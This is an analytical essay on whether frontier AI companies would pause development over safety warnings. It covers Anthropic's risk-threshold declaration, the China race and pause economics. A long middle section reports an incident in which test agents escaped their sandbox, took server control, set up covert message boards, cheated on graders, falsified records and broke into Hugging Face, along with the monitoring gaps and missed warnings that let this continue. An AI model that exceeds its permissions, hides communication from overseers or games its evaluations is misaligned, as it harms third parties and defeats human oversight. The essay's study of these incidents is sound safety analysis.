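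The change does make overriding a warning easier, and in principle more visible. If Halden publishes a 17% chance of danger and its belief that its rival will cause the same harm, the rival can reply that it has already fixed the fault, and employees and directors can ask how Halden arrived at the 0.9. If Halden publishes 7% instead, outsiders won't know there was a difficult decision to question. A company that overrides a warning openly at least keeps the evidence intact for the next decision.

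But readers can get used to such admissions. METR's original 2023 proposal also allowed a developer to continue if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable danger, provided it explicitly told its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that language, and he doubts that using the exception would alarm anyone. If he is right, the same admission in a routine report is unlikely to cause alarm either. NASA set a discouraging precedent by repeatedly waiving the shuttle's launch constraint.

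Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, dropping the promise gives up little safety and may improve the evidence. This is in tension with his other argument, since a promise that nobody would have kept should not have put much pressure on anyone. The promise probably still created pressure, because Anthropic would have had to either pause and fall behind or carry on and publicly break its word. It could avoid both by finding that the threshold had not been crossed.

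### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Events in 2026 provide a first, imperfect test. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two that its threshold required. METR examined a private version of the report and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

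Anthropic had also changed the definition a week before the date in question. Under version 3.4, a steady or slowing pace of progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company said it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, which a steady pace might not indicate. That reason is sensible, but people who doubt the company will notice that the change also made Anthropic less likely to declare the threshold crossed.

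Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. According to Karnofsky, crossing the equivalent line under the old policy would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. As he would have predicted, the company made the declaration after that requirement was gone, and before the behavior of its existing models made it necessary.

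Other explanations are possible. A company that is about to sell shares to the public has strong legal reasons to disclose what it knows about its risks. Its research may also have sped up between July and November. One declaration isn't enough evidence to tell how much each of these factors contributed.

It is also unclear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. The promises in Appendix A refer to a highly capable model that the company has built or is about to build. The filing did not identify the future models it referred to or indicate when they would arrive. Anthropic had said a day earlier that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

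On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He presented the delay as a step the company had taken on its own. A developer with no general promise to pause can evidently still slow down, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of version 3.0. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and suffered an important setback by doing so. Six weeks is a real setback in a close race, though probably not the extended pause he had in mind.

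The delay is weaker evidence about how Anthropic would treat a specific warning that one of its models is misaligned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An ambiguous warning about a single model, such as Halden's eleven records, would fall far short of establishing that. For a case like Halden's, Anthropic has promised to report what it finds and to consider pausing. Its executives would decide the rest after the warning arrived.

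## The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had first noticed agents evading their restrictions more than six weeks earlier, and further signs followed in June and early July. The incident is a rare chance to see how a company with close competitors handled real warnings.

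Most of what outsiders know about those warnings comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The company reconstructed the agents' actions almost minute by minute, but it named no individuals, quoted no internal messages and gave almost no reasons for the decisions of the staff who were watching the agents.

### What staff saw, and when

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. In training runs that spring, however, agents had started leaving one another unauthorised notes on a shared server.

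| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on the board | Nothing that OpenAI has disclosed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | At about this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the internal network | An alert about the scanning led responders to the board |
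| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new board | Nothing that OpenAI has disclosed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing that OpenAI has disclosed |
| 19 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert led responders to the agents and, a day later, to the link with Hugging Face |

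OpenAI has not said which team noticed the trouble in late May, how that team interpreted it or whom it told. According to the company, the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not know about the message board. The May lapse is therefore best described as a failure to pass the warning on. The team may have failed to do so because it misread the trouble, since people seldom alert their superiors to something they consider harmless.

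What happened on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, is harder to excuse by ignorance. The responders on call investigated an alert, traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. They advised that the test did not have to stop, and the agents continued for another week.

Scanning a network during a hacking test is weak evidence of misbehavior, since a well-behaved agent might do it too. Messages between agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate are much stronger evidence, because the task didn't call for them and the setup was supposed to prevent them. Responders probably discounted the messages by treating both as normal side effects of the test, although the published account doesn't include their reasoning. They also seem not to have known that agents had taken administrator control of the server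 the day before the June alert. They found evidence of this only on 5 July.

Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the responders thought the agents were dangerous but judged the test results worth the risk, which would make their advice a case of overriding a warning. News of their discovery of the board did not reach the leaders in charge of the next incident, eight days later.

OpenAI's staff reacted much more strongly to the server failure. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known way in and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They then brought a rebuilt server online, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. This was a quick and thorough response to a security fault. But the agents had broken in to get round an obstacle, so closing one route left them with a reason to look for another, and they were back on the internet early on 8 July.

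The rebuild also cleared the message board, but OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, so staff could still have investigated what the agents had been writing to one another. There is no sign that anyone did before the tests restarted. The July lapse was mainly a failure to investigate, made more likely by the earlier failures to pass on what others had seen.

OpenAI also had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. The reasoning was often frank. During the attack, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and continued in order to get a solution. When the company later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply.

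According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve that monitoring, so the estimate doesn't show what the monitors available in June would have caught.

People outside OpenAI also saw one early sign. In June, OpenAI's agents used a public German wiki as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that one of them created a backup page when the administrator started deleting their posts. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the episode quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. That is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's disclosures, but it doesn't show that anyone at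 the company knew about the wiki in June.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, not yet knowing that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on the shared server prompted a new investigation, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen in the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

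This pattern may have been less clear at the time than it appears now. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many similar alerts its responders had correctly dismissed, and without that number nobody can calculate how alarming the one on 27 June should have been. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could".

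### The six-day outside inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

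Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. They were not typical of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests, because the ones that found the board were usually stuck on impossible tasks. A few agents read the messages and refused to help.

The investigators faced some of the same problems as OpenAI's staff. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warned that they had made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators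 found was a small, obvious test.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential information from the published version. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that some drafting decisions were influenced by its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. METR stood by its conclusions, but an outside investigator that depends on a company's cooperation has a reason to soften its criticism.

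The inquiry did not cover the missed warnings. It dealt almost entirely with events from 7 July onwards, and OpenAI's own response was outside its scope. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this in May, awareness went well beyond one team, but they may equally have learned it during the investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew and decided before the attack.

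### Was competition to blame?

No published account links any of these decisions to a rival, a launch date or lost revenue. OpenAI would have had little reason to volunteer such a link, so its silence is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

The company had a motive to avoid interruptions. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A developer trying to keep up with its rivals might well leave some tests unmonitored to save that much. OpenAI gave a different reason, which was that it had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on its staff's use of frontier models, which it considered riskier.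 Both reasons could be true, since a company has to choose which risks to monitor only if monitoring all of them would take too much time or computing power.

OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, which The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions, gave it another reason to hurry. But OpenAI was under that pressure all year, and its staff handled some warnings well and others badly. So the listing can't explain the decision of 27 June without evidence that it influenced the people who made it.

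Some evidence counts against competition as the explanation. OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so stopping its tests would not have directly delayed a launch, though the investigators did not examine whether the model would have contributed to later products. OpenAI had also recently responded to this kind of problem. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the company had suspended its staff's use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed misbehaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had the same competitors when it suspended that model, but its monitors were running that time.

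Mowshowitz praised that suspension, but wrote in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that people had "become numb" to misaligned models and now reacted only when the problem interfered with a planned release. If he is right, the responders in June may have dismissed the message board because they had grown used to agents misbehaving. Years of competition could have numbed them, but so could years of working with faulty models, much as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings.

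Poor communication is the explanation with the most direct support. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff had been unsure about some of this. Poor communication accounts well for what happened in May and for the leaders' ignorance in July, but not for the advice on 27 June, because those responders had found the board themselves.

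Nobody read the agents' reasoning, probably because there was too much data. OpenAI's later review covered millions of records, more than any team of people could have kept up with. But staff also did little about the few things they had already noticed, and the volume of data can't explain that.

The events of June and early July are both consistent with OpenAI treating the incidents as ordinary security problems. Security staff normally find out how an intruder got in, close the gap and restore the service, and OpenAI's responders did much the same after the server failed. Closing the gap is often enough to stop human intruders, but this routine gives staff no particular reason to ask why the company's own models keep trying to get out. OpenAI observed that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident.

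Competition could still have been an indirect cause of these lapses. A company in a hurry may put off writing its escalation rules and restart its tests as soon as the server works. But organisations without a close rival make the same mistakes, so the mistakes alone are weak evidence that competition played a part. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that rivalry affected how OpenAI handled warnings, and considers these lapses one and a half times as likely if it did. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises only to 60%.

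The public record does not establish whether competition contributed to any of the missed warnings. A message from 27 June mentioning a deadline would be much stronger evidence that it did, as would signs that OpenAI handled similar alerts more cautiously on less commercially important projects. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response, so it may already have some of this information.

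### A warning shot, or a system cheating at its task?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, regards the incident as a major warning. Alan Woodward, the cybersecurity professor who said the agent had not gone rogue, saw it as cheating at the task OpenAI had given it. The investigation found evidence for both views.

ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to cheat by producing the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how they got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

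Woodward's description fits less well in other respects. He reasoned that the agents had done what OpenAI asked, but their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined partly to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group, which a system concerned only with passing its own test would have had no obvious reason to do.

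The two views are compatible to some extent. Cheating describes the agents' goal, and it made little difference to Hugging Face whether they stole its credentials to gain power or to pass a test. The views differ mainly on what to expect next. If impossible tasks and missing safeguards caused the attack, fixing them should largely prevent another. But if the models have a broader tendency to ignore limits when they get stuck, similar incidents should appear in other settings.

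OpenAI's statements and test results have supported both expectations. In July it described the models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". By late August it was describing their behaviour as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world. But in its technical report it attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also had some experimental evidence that better safeguards help. Giving the models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems during the test by a factor of more than 100.

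A third interpretation, from Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment*, is that no company can secure AI agents alone and that the internet's operators will have to cooperate, as they have on earlier threats. This is sensible advice for potential victims, but it doesn't help decide whether OpenAI's responders should have stopped the test in June.

Later events have made the incident look less exceptional. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got stuck on a task and sought help outside its limits, although it did far less damage. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These events don't prove that the models have hidden long-term aims, but they favour Cotra's view over the idea that one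 badly designed test caused an isolated accident.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the experimental model. It also paused much of its other research with frontier models until it could check each project's security. On 18 August it announced that it had gone further, with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. (This is the stage of training in which models earn rewards for completing tasks.)

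The August pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests were continuing, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI paused both because of the Hugging Face incident and because it had found early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. The second reason is partly a concern about misuse, so the pause was not entirely a response to misalignment.

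The pause was still unilateral, since OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would pause too. Anthropic did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios added that "neither is stopping", because both companies were still developing new models.

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. The agent that got stuck on 20 September was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the training run failed to stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under rules OpenAI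 announced in August, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If those rules applied here, they were not yet working well.

In September, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models because of an agent whose first successful message had been a question about the capital of France. It also abandoned further training of the model involved, even though the training process had already penalised the agent's behaviour correctly. In June, by contrast, responders had found a forbidden message board and let the test continue.

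The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training without live internet access. Even a short pause therefore gave the company information it needed. OpenAI has not shown that the pause uncovered every weakness, and METR and Redwood later reported others from a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

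OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra around the end of September because the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz noted that this left Anthropic with the stronger model. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal decision not to ship a product that would have served users badly. A company can make that decision for purely commercial reasons.

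These episodes are good evidence that a developer in a close race can stop important work without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its safety requirements were slowing its releases. A responder who believed in June that competition had made stopping impossible would have been wrong.

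The two training pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would accept a long pause. They lasted 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's development. In the model of Halden's decision, if a company would lose a tenth as much by pausing, the pause is worthwhile at a tenth of the probability of danger, provided that it prevents the same harm. OpenAI could therefore have been right to stop for 11 days over a risk that would not have justified stopping for a year. It also acted under intense public attention, after its agents had attacked another company. Nobody has yet seen whether it would give up months of progress over a private and ambiguous warning like the one its staff received in May.

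## The argument that pausing alone is futile

A developer that considers pausing for months rather than days soon faces the argument that pausing alone is futile, or harmful, because a rival would continue. Many people who make this argument accept that AI could be very dangerous. They use it to explain why they would override a warning, and some of them run the companies that would have to pause.

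### The argument at its strongest

In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on its progress towards AI that designs its own successor, Anthropic wrote that slowing down to deal with the consequences would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. But it warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. A single lab could pause immediately, but Anthropic argued that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because it would change which company leads without getting companies and governments to deliberate together. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was blunter about its decision in February to drop its promise to pause, telling TIME that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

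Dario Amodei applied the argument to a whole country in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. Opponents of American AI laws had said that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct." He didn't trust authoritarian governments to use powerful AI well. He also feared an even race, in which each country would have to worry that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, making the same argument in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

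By this argument, if Halden stops, its customers move to the rival within weeks and some of its best engineers follow. The rival, which looks less hard for faults, trains its next model on schedule. A year later the world has the same dangerous technology, and the one company that would have handled it carefully no longer has any influence, so Halden's large sacrifice has made nobody safer.

This reasoning depends on five premises:

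- The rival would continue.
- The rival is close enough for that to matter.
- The rival's system would be at least as dangerous, or in worse hands.
- A pause would not influence what the rival does.
- Pausing would forfeit the influence over safety that comes with being at the frontier.

None of these premises has to be certain. In Halden's decision, they are reasons to assign a high value to r, the chance that the rival causes the same harm anyway, or to G, the loss if the rival takes the lead. If a premise is weaker than it looks, the stopping threshold falls.

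People also often confuse the argument against a company pausing alone with the argument against a country doing so. If Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google carried on, the American lead over China would hardly change. An executive who cites China as a reason not to pause her own company has to explain why the United States would fall behind if the company paused.

### Would China continue?

Beijing's published plans are mostly about using AI widely. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no target for building artificial general intelligence. Some Chinese companies do aim to build it, as the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said publicly.

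A government that mainly wants to use AI in factories and hospitals has less reason to race towards superintelligence. But its companies would still train better models, because better models are easier to apply. The government's priorities could also change quickly. *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, predicted that China would have a clear path to competing once its leaders recognised the importance of general AI. An American pause might lead them to recognise it, because it would show them that Americans took the technology seriously and that China could take the lead.

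The same evidence can support a more hopeful conclusion, because a government that cares most about applications gives up less by agreeing to limits on frontier AI. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have also warned about AI's threats to security and governance.

NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the state-backed Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back. But Amodei had also asked in the essay for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so this reaction is poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown without them. Bessent's forecast that China "won't pause" is untested, because the United States has never paused.

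Among American companies, the premise that rivals would continue if one paused holds only as long as the government lets them continue. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law could bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, but that he saw nothing comparable between the United States and China.

### How far behind is China?

The usual way to measure the gap is to find how long ago an American model matched the best Chinese one. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests, some private, on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the results. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared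 Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed frontier models.

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the blogger scaling01 calculated in two ways how far it lagged behind the US frontier (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). The newest estimate is from Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November 2026.

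| Measure | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average from 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| US government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK government estimate for open-weight models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 on Epoch's method, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
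| Epoch's index, November 2026 | 6 to 7 months, perhaps growing to 9 |

Most of these estimates fall between four and nine months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei's own estimate is six to 12 months.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 does well. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for the model, but as scaling01 points out, none covered hacking, biology or anything else relevant to safety. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below an American model that was seven months old. A model can therefore be nearly as useful as its rivals for everyday work but well behind them in the abilities that would make it dangerous. Kimi K3 also fell from third in the world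 on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) described a 2.7% difference in scores, reported in Stanford University's annual AI Index, as near parity. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3%. The lag could still be several months, because two models can score almost the same on a test that has become easy for both. Only the lag in time is useful for deciding how long to pause.

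The lag in months measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If American companies stopped, they would need to know something slightly different, which is how long the follower would take to reach the level at which they had stopped. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, between late December 2026 and early March 2027, depending on the trend line used. A pause across the United States in mid-July could therefore have lasted about five to eight months before a Chinese model caught up with the best publicly known American one. This is an extrapolation with a wide margin of error, and it leaves out any stronger models that American companies had kept private, which would make the lead longer.

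### Would a leader's pause slow its followers?

These estimates assume that Chinese developers would keep improving at the same rate with nobody ahead of them. They might not, because they learn a great deal from the leaders. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way. A follower can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, or copy research directions that have worked.

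Suppose a rival is seven months behind and gets a third of its speed from copying the leader. With nothing to copy, it would need 10.5 months to catch up instead of seven. In practice the rival would slow gradually, because it could keep learning from the leader's existing models until it caught up. No one has measured how much of a rival's speed comes from copying. mtslive, in *America First*, thinks it very plausible that pacing American labs would also slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation.

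In his account of Anthropic's strategy, Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that slows down should slow the field to some extent, and the rest of the world would not simply continue as before.

Access to chips also limits how quickly China can catch up. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Amodei told ChinaTalk that smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips into China, but that a million would be much harder. An American pause would not improve Chinese chips, and American companies would still have the computing power to speed up again afterwards, so if they lost the lead for a few months, they might regain it.

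A company could also stop rivals from copying its newest models by keeping them private while it trained stronger ones. That would protect its lead but do little about misalignment, because a model can be dangerous even when only its developer is using it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### A pause that fits inside the lead

Whether the rival is close enough to matter depends on how long the pause lasts. In 2025 Amodei gave ChinaTalk the example of the United States having a two-year lead and spending six months of it making its systems safe. It would still be ahead afterwards. Stopping indefinitely, by contrast, would use up any lead unless the rival stopped too.

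By that standard, the pauses of 2026 were small. If the American lead is seven months, OpenAI's 25-day pause equaled about 12% of it, and Anthropic's six-week delay about 20%. Those figures overstate the effect on the American lead, because other American developers kept working in each case. A company's lead over its American rivals is much shorter. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so a company that pauses can easily lose its place in the industry without affecting the country's lead.

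In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He estimated that China was six to 12 months behind. Pausing until China caught up would therefore provide a year at most, and possibly only six months. Any more time would have to come from a longer lead or from an agreement with China.

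A country that uses up its lead on one pause also can't use it for a later one. There is a case for saving the lead until systems are more dangerous, but someone has to judge when to pause, and there will always be a reason to wait longer.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that Americans treat any Chinese strength as a sign that China is winning, even when it has little to do with frontier AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Others worry about Chinese researchers going home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

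The politics of 2026 support Qian's complaint. When Kimi K3 seemed to show that China had nearly caught up, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation. In September President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Each position is reasonable by itself, but if a narrow lead and a wide lead are both reasons to continue, no lead of any size could favour a pause. Anyone who offers China's progress as a reason to continue should be able to say what size of lead would justify slowing down.

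### What does winning gain?

The premise about the rival's system combines the claim that the rival would build something at least as dangerous with the claim that the rival would do worse things with it. People tend to treat these as one claim, although a government can misuse only an AI that it controls.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. It hardly matters which country builds such an AI if that country then loses control of it.

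A rough calculation shows when fear of China winning justifies racing. Suppose an American AI under human control is worth 100, a Chinese one under human control is worth 20, and an AI that nobody controls is worth 0. Suppose also that if America races, it is certain to win but has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI, which makes racing worth 60. If a pause would cut that chance to 20% but might let China win, with a 40% chance of losing control of the Chinese AI, then pausing is better as long as China's chance of winning is below about 29%.

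If an AI under Chinese control would be as bad as one that nobody controls, the limit falls only to 25%. The extra hostility towards China makes little difference here because the official in this example already thought a Chinese victory was very bad. The chance of losing control matters much more. If racing carries a 10% chance of losing control, and a pause would cut it to 5%, the limit drops to about 6%. Someone who thinks her own country's AI is nearly safe can reasonably let fear of China decide the matter, but she first has to judge the danger accurately, and that fear is not a reason to ignore a warning.

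It is hard to tell whether American or Chinese systems are more dangerous. scaling01 says that American labs test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones do, and that this may delay their releases by a month. Yet the worst misalignment incidents disclosed in 2026 involved American models. American developers may have had more incidents because their models were more capable, or they may have disclosed more of them.

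A rival that relies on copying may copy the leader's faults too. That raises r, which counts against pausing, but it also means that fixing the leader's system could improve the rival's. Amodei told ChinaTalk he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. If China mostly imitates American AI, making American AI safer could make Chinese AI safer too.

### What a pause tells a rival

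A rival can easily dismiss an appeal for caution, because a company gives up little by making one. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone insincere to take. Pausing is such a signal, because a company that privately thought its models were safe would have little reason to give up months of revenue.

Suppose a rival's executives think there is a 25% chance that Halden really believes its agents are dangerous. A company with that belief is perhaps twice as likely to publish a warning as one without it, so a warning raises their estimate to 40%. If a company with that belief is ten times as likely to pause, a pause raises their estimate to 77%. The executives might still think Halden was mistaken, but they would have a better reason to check their own agents.

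The fictional *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* imagines Anthropic pausing. Analysts in the story estimate that the company has lost $150 billion to $250 billion in value, and investors begin to ask whether other developers will pause for similar reasons. Real calls for a pause have met more skepticism. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that *When AI builds itself* came out days after Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock-market listing. Calling for everyone to slow down had not yet cost Anthropic anything, so readers in Shanghai could suspect another motive.

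A little evidence suggests that developers influence each other. Anthropic first said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, but by 2 September Fortune (2026) was reporting recent training pauses at both companies. OpenAI's example may have influenced Anthropic, but some people in the industry credited an open letter that employees published in July, and Anthropic had also found break-ins by its own models. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, so the incident itself may have persuaded him more than OpenAI's response did.

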